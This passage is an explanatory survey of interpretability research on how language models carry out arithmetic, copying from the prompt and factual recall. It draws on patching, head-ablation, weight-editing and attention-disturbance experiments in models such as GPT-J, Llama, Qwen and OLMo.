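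The rankings for the three formats overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when Naganna and colleagues included more neurons. So the most important neurons tend to be common to all three formats, while lower-ranked ones are more often specific to one.

Two removal experiments tested what the shared neurons contribute:

- **Keep-only.** Naganna and colleagues replaced the activations of all other late MLP neurons with their averages. For addition and subtraction, roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer restored almost the full signal for the correct answer. Multiplication and division improved more gradually.
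- **Knockout.** They replaced only the shared neurons with their averages. The signal for the correct answer fell quickly, but hardly changed when they did the same to an equal number of random neurons.

The model therefore needs these neurons, and for addition and subtraction they can do nearly all of the late MLPs' work. Neither experiment shows that they can do the whole calculation, because both left the attention heads and the earlier layers intact. Together with *All for One*, these results suggest that the formats differ mainly in how the model finds the operands and brings them to the last token, and that it then uses the same late neurons.

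The shared neurons also seem to have similar functions in each format. Naganna and colleagues sorted them by type of rule, and the types assigned in each pair of formats overlapped by 75% on average. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the most common types concerned the result's digits, remainder or range. Fewer neurons matched patterns in the operands. This fits the evidence from GPT-J that the later MLPs mostly carry information about the result.

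The earlier comparison of digits and words in GPT-J looked at the output of one layer. Naganna and colleagues extend it to individual neurons across many layers of three newer models, and show that removing the neurons shared between formats harms the answer. But the answer is a numeral in all their formats, so some of the shared neurons may only help to write "95". This is less of a concern for the GPT-J comparison, because its answers were words in one format and digits in the other.

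## Why do copying and factual recall depend on other components?

In GPT-J, the late last-token MLPs account for only 8.7% of the effect in copying and 4.2% in factual recall, probably because attention can bring a nearly finished answer to the last token in both tasks. That answer is a number from the story in copying and a fact the model has already looked up at the subject in recall.

### How an attention head copies

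Two pairs of matrices determine what an attention head does. The first pair, W_Q and W_K, determines which positions the head takes information from. At its own position i, the head multiplies the residual stream by W_Q to get a query. At every position j up to i, it multiplies the residual stream by W_K to get a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( (W_Q hᵢ) · (W_K hⱼ) / √d )

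Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the 7 has a score of 4, the 2 has a score of 1 and all other scores are far lower, the 7 gets about 95% of the weight and the 2 about 5%.

The second pair, W_V and W_O, determines what the head adds to the residual stream:

output = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V hⱼ

In a head that copies, these two matrices turn a token's vector into one that raises the logit of the same token, whether that token is a 2 or a 7. If the question changes from pears to apples, only the weights aᵢⱼ have to change.

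Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how much a model's answers can depend on attention weights in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B questions, each with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and changed the attention weights in 20 of the model's 672 heads. The model originally answered 59% of the questions correctly. Putting more weight on the right document raised this to 91.6%, and putting less weight on it lowered it to 32%, close to the 27.6% the model achieved when none of the documents contained the answer.

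When the model answered wrongly without any intervention, even the attention head most focused on the right document gave it a weight of only 0.11 on average, while one of the wrong documents got 0.20. A model that answers that Paul has 2 pears may likewise have attended to the wrong place and correctly copied the number it found there.

### Induction heads

The best-known copying mechanism completes a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "gate 7" and later contains the word "gate" again. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of the 7 also holds information about "gate". At the second "gate", a head in a later layer has a query that matches positions preceded by "gate". This head puts most of its attention weight on the 7 and makes "7" more likely as the next token.

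*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls the second of these an induction head and defines it by two properties, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying). The random tokens rule out recall, because the model can't have learned in training that one of them follows another.

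Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may be responsible for most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, but their evidence for large models is mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence for somewhat larger models. When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

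### Retrieval heads

Most questions about a text don't repeat the words just before the answer, so an induction head alone can't answer them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy in this more general situation. They hid a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only from that sentence. A head gets credit for a token if the model outputs a token from the needle and the head's highest attention weight at that moment is on the same token in the needle. Its retrieval score is

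score = (needle tokens for which the head gets credit) / (all tokens in the needle)

A head credited with nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1. Only about 3 to 6% of heads in the models they tested qualified, while 45 to 73% scored zero. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100, while switching off random heads had a much smaller effect. On questions about news articles too recent for the model to have known from training, switching off retrieval heads lowered the score by up to 23.1%.

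Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found retrieval heads in four models with seven to eight billion weights. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off 87 of them lowered accuracy at retrieving a hidden passphrase from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect on accuracy. Bayram distinguishes retrieval heads from induction heads, which respond to a repeated token nearby in the pattern. Retrieval heads copy whatever the question requires, often from far away, though the same head may do both.

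However, which heads count as retrieval heads depends partly on the test. Bayram compared two detection methods on Qwen2.5-7B, and the resulting lists had only 22% of their heads in common. Both methods can identify a group of heads that matters without giving a definitive list.

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on exam questions, questions that require several facts, and school-level word problems. Switching off retrieval heads reduced performance considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning, but hardly at all when it answered directly. They suggest that direct answers come mostly from the model's own knowledge. This is plausible for the exam questions, but the weights can't contain the answer to a new word problem. Perhaps the model solved so few word problems without written reasoning that its accuracy could hardly fall, or perhaps other heads moved the operands to the last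 token.

### Finding the number of pears

The answer to "Paul has 7 pears and 2 apples. How many pears does Paul have?" can be copied from the prompt, but an induction head would get it wrong. At the second "pears", it would predict "and", the word that follows the first "pears". To copy the right number, the model also has to keep track of which number belongs to which fruit, a task researchers call binding.

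Binding is difficult here because GPT-J can't use later words. "Pears" comes after the 7, so nothing at the position of the 7 can show that it counts pears. The model has to store the connection somewhere else or in another form.

An attention head at "pears" could bring over information about the previous word, as in the first step of induction, so that the position of "pears" also holds a 7. Alternatively, the model could link the two words with a shared label. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used interventions to show that sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models attach matching vectors to things and their properties. In a text about a green square and a blue circle, "green" and "square" get one label and "blue" and "circle" another. Similarly, the 7 and "pears" could both get a label for the first pair, and the model could give the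 7 this label before reaching the noun.

With either form of binding, the model could find the answer as follows:

1. **Tie each number to its noun.** The model connects 7 with "pears" and 2 with "apples" while processing the story.
2. **Match the noun in the question.** At the second "pears", a head attends to the first "pears" and brings over the label or the number stored there.
3. **Tell the last token what to look for.** Attention moves information about the requested fruit to the end of the prompt.
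4. **Move the number.** This information becomes part of the query at the last token, so a head there attends to the position that holds the 7 and adds the 7 to the residual stream.

This is a reconstruction from studies of other tasks, and GPT-J may combine some of these steps. For instance, if the number was already stored at the noun, the second step could bring it to the question, and the last token could copy it from there. But the reconstruction fits the patching results. Changing "pears" to "apples" changes which noun the model matches, and patching had its largest effect at the changed word.

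It also shows why Wu and colleagues' score could miss some of the heads involved. If the last head takes the 7 from the position of "pears", its highest attention weight is on "pears" rather than on the "7" that the model outputs, so this retrieval doesn't add to its score. The detector in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* is designed to find heads that retrieve information without attending to the exact token the model outputs.

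Once attention has copied the 7, the late MLPs have little effect on the answer. Suppose attention adds 8 to the logit difference between "7" and "2", and the late MLPs add another 1. If we overwrite these MLPs' outputs with those from the version about apples, they favour "2" by 1 instead. The difference falls from 9 to 7, and the model still answers "7". When the model computes a sum, attention supplies only the operands, so the answer depends much more on the MLPs.

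Late MLPs can adjust how strongly a model relies on what it has copied. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied last-layer neurons that mainly affect how confident a model is. They gave the small model Phi-1.5 a false statement followed by the beginning of the same sentence, then replaced the activations of 12 such neurons with their averages. Among prompts the model had originally completed from memory, 0.4% switched to the false statement, compared with an average of 0.2% when random neurons were replaced. Among prompts where it had originally given some other answer, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The neurons seem to suppress copying, but they rarely determine the answer.

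### How a fact gets from the subject to the answer

A question about the number of days in a week contains no 7 for attention to copy. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to investigate where such answers come from. This method adds noise to the subject and then restores one part of the model at a time. They applied it to about 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly.

Restoration helped most in the middle layers at the last token of the subject and in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for attention. This token is a natural place for the lookup, because the model has processed the full name only once it reaches that token. In "Space Needle", for example, "Space" alone doesn't identify the subject.

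Modica and colleagues found the same two places in a Llama 2 model and, when the questions were in text, in a version of it trained to process speech. When they gave the speech-trained model recordings of the same kinds of facts, the effect at the subject was much weaker and more spread out.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, explain how the information gets from the first place to the second. They blocked attention between chosen positions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and examined what the activations at the subject encoded. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they describe three steps:

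1. **Enrichment.** Early MLPs add many facts about Beats Music to the residual stream at the last token of its name, including ones that the prompt doesn't ask about.
2. **The relation arrives.** Attention brings information about "is owned by" to the last token of the prompt.
3. **Extraction.** Attention heads at the last token take the fitting attribute, Apple, from the enriched subject.

The third step resembles the last step in copying, since a head uses what the question asks for to select information from an earlier position. But the prompt doesn't contain "Apple". The head can get it from information that the early MLPs added. Geva and colleagues also found that these heads' matrices often encode connections between subjects and attributes. Such a head could turn "week" into "7" while moving it, so attention can also supply some of the knowledge.

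Word order may affect how a model recalls the number of days in a week. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes first, so the model enriches its representation of the subject before it processes what the prompt asks. In "How many days are in a week?", the model has already processed "How many days" when it reaches "week", so it could focus on the 7 there. In "A week has this many days:", it would have to wait until "days".

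These steps explain why patching has its largest effects at the subject. For example, one prompt might be about the capital of France and the other about the capital of Italy. An early MLP at the country's name affects which facts are available there, so it also affects everything that attention later takes from that position. The late MLPs at the last token act mostly after attention has brought the answer there.

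Patching alone couldn't show that the model retrieves the fact at the subject, because the prompts differed only in their subject. Geva and colleagues avoided this problem by blocking attention, which leaves the prompt unchanged. They found that the last token depends on information from the subject mainly in later layers, after the early MLPs have enriched the subject's representation. They also showed that the subject's activations encode far fewer of its attributes without those MLPs. These results make it more likely that the early effects in GPT-J come from retrieving facts as well as from representing the subject's name.

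### Do late MLPs help with facts after all?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give late MLPs a larger role in recall in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They studied models with 124 million to 176 billion weights, using prompts that begin with solved examples. They used early decoding to track the top prediction at the last token from layer to layer. For a question about Poland's capital, the top prediction was first "Poland" and some layers later "Warsaw".

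They traced this change to an MLP that adds a vector v to the residual stream. The same vector also works for other countries:

Poland + v ≈ Warsaw
China + v ≈ Beijing

Similarly, in word2vec, an older method for representing words as vectors, the vector from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the one from "king" to "queen".

To test whether this mechanism is specific to memory, Merullo and colleagues removed the late-layer MLPs and compared tasks in which the model must recall the answer with tasks in which the answer is in the prompt. In BLOOM, their largest model, accuracy fell by 73% when the answer had to come from memory and by 17% when it was in the prompt. This result, obtained without patching, supports the idea that copying depends relatively little on late MLPs.

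But these two figures come from a task about capital letters, in which the model has to turn a colour such as "silver" into "Silver". They don't cover Merullo and colleagues' separate test on world capitals. Capitalizing a word uses knowledge from training, but it isn't much like recalling a fact about the world. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests that the two may even depend on different parts of a model's activations. The vector for "boat", for example, has to encode both that boats float and that the word starts with "b". According to the paper, arithmetic on meanings works well only in the part of the activations that encodes meaning, while spelling tasks need another part.

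At first, the result seems hard to reconcile with the low share for facts in GPT-J. If a late MLP turns Poland into Warsaw, patching it should have a large effect. But the prompts in each of Stolfo and colleagues' factual pairs ask for the same relation and differ only in the subject. If the MLP adds the same vector v for Poland and China, patching replaces v with v:

| Intervention on the MLP | Question about Poland | Effect |
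|---|---|---|
| None | Poland + v ≈ Warsaw | |
| Patch from the question about China | Poland + v ≈ Warsaw | None |
| Remove the MLP's output | Poland | The model loses the answer |

A late MLP could thus be essential for recalling capitals and still have an indirect effect of zero. In practice, the vectors will differ somewhat between countries, which would produce a small effect. The low share therefore shows that the late MLPs carry little information about the identity of the prompt's subject, but not that the model can recall facts without them.

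We could test this by keeping the subject and changing the relation, for example from Poland's capital to Poland's official language, which is the equivalent of changing "sum" to "product" in arithmetic. If Merullo and colleagues are right, the late last-token MLPs should then have a much larger share.

The two studies also differ in the relations they test and in how they intervene on MLPs. Merullo and colleagues cover only one-to-one relations, such as countries and capitals. Only two of the six relations in the GPT-J experiment are clearly one-to-one, and a single vector is less likely to work for places of birth or native languages. Removing many MLPs at once can also do general damage that patching one at a time doesn't.

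Geva and colleagues also differ from this account in finding that attention usually extracts the finished answer. Merullo and colleagues speculate that their result is connected to subject enrichment. Perhaps attention brings over a mixture of facts about Poland in which the country's name is strongest at first, and the late MLP then strengthens the capital. In that case, both attention and late MLPs would help select the answer, but the knowledge about Poland would still come mostly from earlier components.

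### When the prompt contradicts memory

A prompt can put copying and recall in conflict. If it states that a week has 8 days and then asks how many days are in a week, copying gives 8 and recall gives 7. Existing experiments mostly use capitals, companies and languages instead of numbers, but the conflict is the same.

Whether a model gives the memorized answer or the one in the prompt depends heavily on the prompt and the model. *Memory vs. Context?* compared 31 models and found that larger ones tend to favour memory. Every model gave the false answer more probability after a coherent passage supporting it than after a single false sentence, with a median increase of 0.19. Rewording only the question changed Qwen3-14B's rate of giving the memorized capital by 95 percentage points. Early decoding showed a clear preference for one of the two answers only in the second half of the layers.

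Farahani and colleagues tried to switch models between copying an answer from the prompt and recalling one from memory. They collected prompts in which a false answer appears either in a claim about the subject or in an unrelated sentence. They subtracted the average activations for the first kind of prompt from those for the second, then added the resulting vector to the residual stream at varying strengths. Adding it in one direction should make the model ignore the prompt and use memory, while adding it in the opposite direction should make the model copy.

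A strength of 3 was enough to induce copying, whether applied at the false answer, the subject or the last token, and the model's text stayed fluent. Restoring recall took a strength of 30, worked only at the false answer and made the text less fluent. When it worked, attention to the false answer collapsed and attention to the subject increased, and the memorized answer then became more likely. We would expect this if recall requires attention to extract the answer from the subject. The contribution of the MLPs changed only slightly.

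Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, in the sense that it takes weaker steering and causes fewer side effects. However, steering towards copying often had a lower success rate. On one set of questions, Gemma2-2B gave the copied answer in up to 34% of cases after steering towards copying, and the memorized answer in up to 66% after steering towards recall.

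The experiment may also have favoured copying, because its instructions tell the model to copy the answer from the text if possible and otherwise to use its own knowledge. Steering towards recall therefore has to overcome the instructions as well as the false claim. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have influenced their results. They also tested only models with one or two billion weights, and the effects were weaker in the smallest.

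If copying and recall used separate attention heads, we could control whether a model copies or recalls by switching off one group. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that the later layers contain two such groups, "context heads" and "memory heads". By removing selected heads, the researchers increased the use of memory by 44% and the use of the prompt by 38.5%.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that these roles can reverse. They asked Gemma-2b for the capitals of countries after giving it either one false sentence or a coherent passage supporting the false answer. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer with the single-sentence prompts.

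| Removed head (layer, number) | False answer after one sentence | False answer after a coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

After one sentence, all four heads suppressed copying. After a coherent passage, the last two supported it, since without them the false answer became less likely and the memorized one more likely. Both kinds of prompt are about the same capitals, so a difference in subject can't explain the reversal.

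The effects of several heads also aren't additive. After a coherent passage, the memorized answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the single best head raised it to 0.12, removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong explain both results by noting that a head's effect depends on what earlier layers have put into the residual stream. *Memory vs. Context?* cites the reversal but doesn't test individual heads, so the direct evidence for it comes mainly from Gemma-2b.

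A head's matrices stay the same across prompts, but its queries, its keys and the information it moves all depend on the prompt, which makes the reversal less surprising. At the last token, the same head could take a 7 from a story about pears in one prompt and from the enriched vector for "week" in another. A list of heads that matter for copying in one type of prompt may therefore not apply to another type, even in the same model.

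## Do other interventions separate the three tasks in the same way?

Patching GPT-J's late last-token MLPs separates arithmetic from both copying and recall. Other interventions divide the tasks differently. When researchers disabled attention heads that retrieve answers from a text, performance on sums and factual recall held steady. An edit to MLP weights impaired both sums and factual recall but hardly affected answers to questions about a given text. When researchers disturbed the queries and keys that determine attention, performance on mathematical word problems and copying collapsed, while factual recall declined less.

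### Disabling the heads that supply the answer

The original test for retrieval heads can miss a head that doesn't attend to the exact token the model outputs. Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character lives in Paris. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and add a vector to the residual stream that makes "Yuki" more likely. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* therefore scores heads by how much they add towards the right answer. For each position j in the text, a head contributes

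φⱼ = aⱼ × (u · W_O W_V hⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the head's attention weight on position j, and W_O W_V hⱼ is the vector it would add if all its attention were on that position. The model uses the vector u to calculate the answer token's logit. So φⱼ is roughly how much the head raises the logit of "Yuki" by attending to position j. In one of the paper's illustrations, a head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so its φ is about 0. Another head gives it a weight of only 0.08 but has a φ of 1.3, so a test based on attention alone would pick the wrong head.

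Some heads would make "Yuki" more likely regardless of the text. To exclude them, the researchers add up φ over the sentence that contains the answer and subtract the average contribution of an equally long stretch of other text. In a worked example with 3,000 tokens, the 12 tokens of the sentence contribute 4.7, and the other 2,988 together contribute 58.3. On average, 12 of those other tokens contribute 12 × 58.3/2,988 = 0.23, so the difference is 4.47. A head's final score is this difference averaged over many answers.

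The researchers then disabled the highest-scoring heads, gave the model 800 new, similar questions, and measured the overlap between its answers and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 of these heads disabled, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.401 to 0.000. With 50 heads from the original test disabled, it fell only to 0.292. Disabling random heads, or heads that support the right answer mainly from other parts of the text, had little effect, so the drop to zero came from losing the relevant sentence and not just from losing any support for the right token.

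According to the paper, facts and arithmetic stayed near their normal level. The researchers tested facts with questions about cities and 100 questions about well-known subjects, such as "Who is the mother of Jesus?", and arithmetic with additions and subtractions of two numbers. They summarize the contrast in a dissociation score:

DS = (R₀ − R)/R₀ − (P₀ − P)/P₀

R is the score on retrieval and P the average accuracy on the other three tests. R₀ and P₀ are their values before the intervention. A DS of 1 means retrieval is gone and average accuracy on the other tests has not fallen. In all six models tested (8 to 32 billion weights), this way of choosing heads reached a higher DS than the alternatives.

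P combines two tests of facts with one of arithmetic. Suppose a model answers everything correctly at first, and the intervention then makes it get 30% of the sums wrong but none of the facts. P falls by only 10%, and DS is still 0.9 if retrieval fails completely. The appendices also plot only the combined accuracy. If that accuracy hardly changes, arithmetic can't have collapsed, but it could have fallen by up to three times as much as the average, or more if the model got better at facts. The experiment is good evidence that arithmetic depends on these heads much less than retrieval does, but it doesn't show that arithmetic depends on them as little as factual recall does.

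The fall to 0.000 also exaggerates the effect on simple copying. The researchers also tested the same heads with questions that lead directly to words in the text. Performance fell in five of the six models, but by less. "How many pears does Paul have?" is probably closer to these questions, because it repeats the noun from the story.

Ranking heads by the effect of patching each one alone would have produced a different list. In Qwen3-8B, only two of the ten heads with the largest patching effects were also among the ten with the highest scores, and in Gemma-3-12B only three were. The researchers therefore claim only that the 50 heads matter as a group.

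### Deleting weights that few texts depend on

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited MLP weights to stop a model from reciting its training data, then checked which other abilities suffered. (Jack Merullo also led the 2023 study on recalling capitals by vector arithmetic.)

Their edit relies on the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts text. Training changes the weights to lower it. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in the trained weights. The loss has high curvature in a direction if a small change that way would raise it steeply, and the direction is flat if the change would hardly raise it.

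A small change to the right weights can ruin a model's recitation of a memorized passage, but different passages depend on different directions in weight space. Suppose a change in one direction raises the loss by 10 for a single passage and by nothing for 9,999 others. The average rise is 0.001. If a change in another direction raises the loss by 0.1 for every passage, the average rise is a hundred times as large. The directions behind memorized passages therefore have low curvature when the loss is averaged over many texts, while directions that help with all kinds of text have higher curvature.

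Merullo and colleagues used this to edit OLMo-2 7B as follows:

1. **Collect statistics.** They ran the model on about 20 million tokens. For each MLP weight matrix W, they recorded its inputs and how sensitive the loss was to changes in its outputs.
2. **Split the matrix.** They wrote W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ. Each component responds to one pattern in the input, vⱼ, by producing one pattern in the output, uᵢ.
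3. **Estimate the curvature.** For each component, this is λᵢ × μⱼ. The number μⱼ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs, and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern.
4. **Delete the flat components.** They kept those with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

They did this in layers 23 to 25 of 32, for the two matrices that an MLP applies to its input. They had searched for settings that suppressed memorized text without damaging the model much in general. The edit affects late MLPs, like the ones that mattered for arithmetic in GPT-J, but at every token position. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

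| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The comparison between open-book and closed-book questions is particularly useful because one benchmark, TriviaQA, appears in both forms. After the edit, the model's score fell from 0.780 to 0.648 when it had to answer from memory, but only from 0.760 to 0.720 when it also received the relevant Wikipedia page. The page improved the score only after the edit, so before the edit the model may often have answered from memory even when it had the page. A comparison in which the model had to use the page from the start might show an even larger difference between copying and recall.

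Recall also fell more for some facts than for others. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities changed little. Merullo and colleagues connect this difference to how often the two parts of a fact appear together in training data, though they took their rough ordering of the facts from an older model.

In mathematics, the calculation itself seems to fail. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both correctly calculate 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. Both then write the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but the original model gives 260 and the edited one gives 220. The edited model had copied all three numbers correctly and chosen the right operation.

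This is a single example, and Merullo and colleagues say that the two models' answers were not always so similar. But the broader results fit the same pattern. Across 27 reasoning tasks, the average score fell only from 49.9% to 47.5%, while multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6% and counting objects from 62.4% to 39.6%. The score on true-or-false logic expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the edit removed memorized sums or directions that the model needs for precise calculation.

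The edit left the attention matrices unchanged, which gave copying an advantage. Copying could still have failed, because heads in later layers receive what the edited MLPs add to the residual stream, and because the model might have needed its late MLPs to turn a copied answer into a prediction. The open-book results show that neither problem was serious. They don't show that copying relies on weights with high curvature, since Merullo and colleagues never removed the flat directions from attention. If they did, accuracy on open-book questions might fall as much as on closed-book ones. The difference between arithmetic and logical reasoning is harder to attribute to the choice of MLPs, because there is no obvious way for the model to do either task without them.

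The grouping of the tasks varies even among edits to MLPs. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of unwanted text to learn which individual MLP weights to switch off. BalancedSubnet reduced recitation of similar text to 6%, while the model kept 98% of its closed-book TriviaQA score. It also kept 90% of its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 66% after the curvature edit. But BalancedSubnet was much worse at suppressing famous quotations unlike its examples. The model still recited 60% of them, compared with 16% after the curvature edit. Arithmetic seems to suffer much less when an edit targets particular passages than when it removes narrowly used weights in general.

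### Disturbing what attention finds

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) intervened on attention in Gemma2-9B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*). A few entries in an attention head's queries and keys are far larger than the rest, so they can largely determine how well a query matches a key. Jin and colleagues call an entry massive if its size over the whole prompt is more than five times the head's average.

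Another intervention replaced the largest entries in the queries and keys with an average value while the model processed the prompt, but not while it wrote its answer. This changes where the heads attend but not the matrices that determine what they add to the residual stream.

Before running the experiment, Jin and colleagues divided their tasks into those that depend on the prompt and those that depend on stored knowledge. The first group consists of word problems, movie reviews and a copying task in which the model must find a passkey in repetitive filler text. The second group consists of questions about facts. The table gives the range across the three models.

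| Task | Required answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | A number | 77–87% | 4–16% |
| Six-digit passkey | The digits | 100% | 2–9% |
| Longer passkeys | The digits | 100% | 0–1% |
| Movie reviews | Positive or negative | 95–97% | 2–11% |
| Locations of cities | True or false | 98–100% | 76–88% |
| Other facts | Yes or no | 81–96% | 64–82% |

(The paper's text says that passkey accuracy fell to between 0 and 2%, but its own results go up to 9%.)

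These percentages make factual recall look more robust than it is. Random guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions about facts right, but almost no word problems or passkeys. We can correct for this by counting only the accuracy above 50%. Llama3-8B's accuracy on art, for example, fell from 93.5% to 64%, so it kept 14 of its 43.5 points above chance, or about a third. Across all models and types of facts, the models kept between 32 and 77% of their accuracy above chance, typically about half. On GSM8K they kept 5 to 19%. Factual recall therefore declined less than performance on word problems, but still considerably.

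Passkeys are also a stricter test, since every digit has to be right. A model that gets each digit right two thirds of the time reproduces a six-digit passkey only about 9% of the time.

The models scored 11% or less on movie reviews, where guessing would give 50%, which suggests that the disturbance did more than make them misread the text. In the answers Jin and colleagues show, Gemma2-9B responded to one review by encouraging the user to make a film, and Llama3-8B sometimes wrote a review of its own. These models had apparently lost track of the task. If the same happened with word problems, the low scores are weak evidence about arithmetic in particular. The questions about facts are only a sentence or two long, which may have made it easier for the models to keep track of the task.

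As a control, Jin and colleagues replaced the smallest entries instead, and performance hardly changed. But small entries contribute little to the match between a query and a key, so replacing them disturbs attention much less. A better control would change other entries enough to disturb attention equally.

Rounding a model's weights, a common way to compress it, is a milder intervention that provides some support. Some rounding methods are designed to protect the effects of massive values. GPTQ isn't, and it reduced Llama3-8B's performance on word problems to about 75% of normal while leaving its recall of facts nearly unchanged. Two methods that do protect these effects preserved performance on both tasks. The model could still do word problems after GPTQ, so a general breakdown is a less likely explanation here.

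Jin and colleagues also told models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. Judged by the real location, the undisturbed Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered questions like this correctly about half the time. Both did better than chance when their attention was disturbed. This fits the idea that a model with disturbed attention relies less on the prompt and more on memory.

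However, the pattern doesn't hold for every model. The three main models use rotary position encoding, a common method that represents word order by rotating parts of the queries and keys. Jin and colleagues also tested Jamba-1.5-mini, which doesn't use it. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.8% to 50.2%, so it kept 69% of its original accuracy. Its accuracy on cities fell from 96.5% to 75.2%, so it kept 54% of its accuracy above chance. Proportionally, it lost at least as much accuracy on facts as on word problems.

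### Why arithmetic changes sides

The table lists the interventions, with the 2023 patching results for comparison. The figures use different measures, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Intervention | Arithmetic | Copying | Recall | Arithmetic behaves like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching late last-token MLPs in GPT-J | 40.2% of the total effect | 8.7% | 4.2% | Neither |
| Disabling 50 heads in Qwen3-8B | Near normal, averaged with facts | 0.401 → 0.000 | Near normal, averaged with arithmetic | Recall |
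| Deleting flat weight directions in OLMo-2 7B | 66–74% kept | 93–99% kept | 74–86% kept | Recall |
| Disturbing large query and key entries in three models | 5–19% kept | 0–9% kept | 32–77% kept, above chance | Copying |

Different test questions explain part of this. The arithmetic questions are short sums in the first two rows but mostly word problems in the last two. The copying questions range from picking one of two numbers to answering questions about a Wikipedia page. But the last two rows both include GSM8K, and the results on it still differ. After the weight edit, OLMo-2 7B kept 66% of its GSM8K score, and its copying was nearly intact. The models in the other row lost most of their GSM8K score, and their copying collapsed. So at least some of the difference seems to come from the intervention, although the models differ too.

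The most likely reason is that arithmetic needs attention to bring in the operands and specialized MLP weights to combine them. Copying relies mainly on attention, and recall mainly on knowledge in the weights. Damaging specialized MLP weights should therefore hurt arithmetic and recall, while damaging attention should hurt arithmetic and copying.

Logic puzzles are a useful comparison because they also require a model to combine information from the prompt. The weight edit did little harm to performance on them. But when Jin and colleagues disturbed attention, Qwen2.5-7B's score on puzzles such as "A > B, B > C, what is the relation between A and C?" fell from 0.77 to 0.03. Logical reasoning therefore followed the same pattern as copying, while both interventions impaired arithmetic. This suggests that arithmetic needs specialized weights that other reasoning doesn't.

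This explanation suggests that disabling retrieval heads might hurt accuracy on sums, but apparently it didn't. One reason could be that the researchers chose heads by scoring their contributions towards the answer. Such a score can easily miss a head that carries an operand. In "What is 47 + 23?", for example, a head that brings 47 to the last token adds information about 47, but the answer is 70. The scoring also favoured late layers in Qwen3-8B, where the ten highest-scoring groups of heads are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. In the models where researchers have traced addition, the operands arrive much earlier. But the focus on late layers can't be the whole explanation, because the highest-scoring groups in Gemma-3-12B range from the first layer to the last, and disabling them also left the combined accuracy on facts and sums near normal.

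The length of the prompt probably also matters. The researchers disabled a head by replacing its queries with an average query, which spreads its attention almost evenly over the text. In a text of 3,000 tokens, a 12-token sentence gets about 0.4% of the attention. In a ten-token sum, each token still gets about 10%, so a disabled head can pass on some information about the operands.

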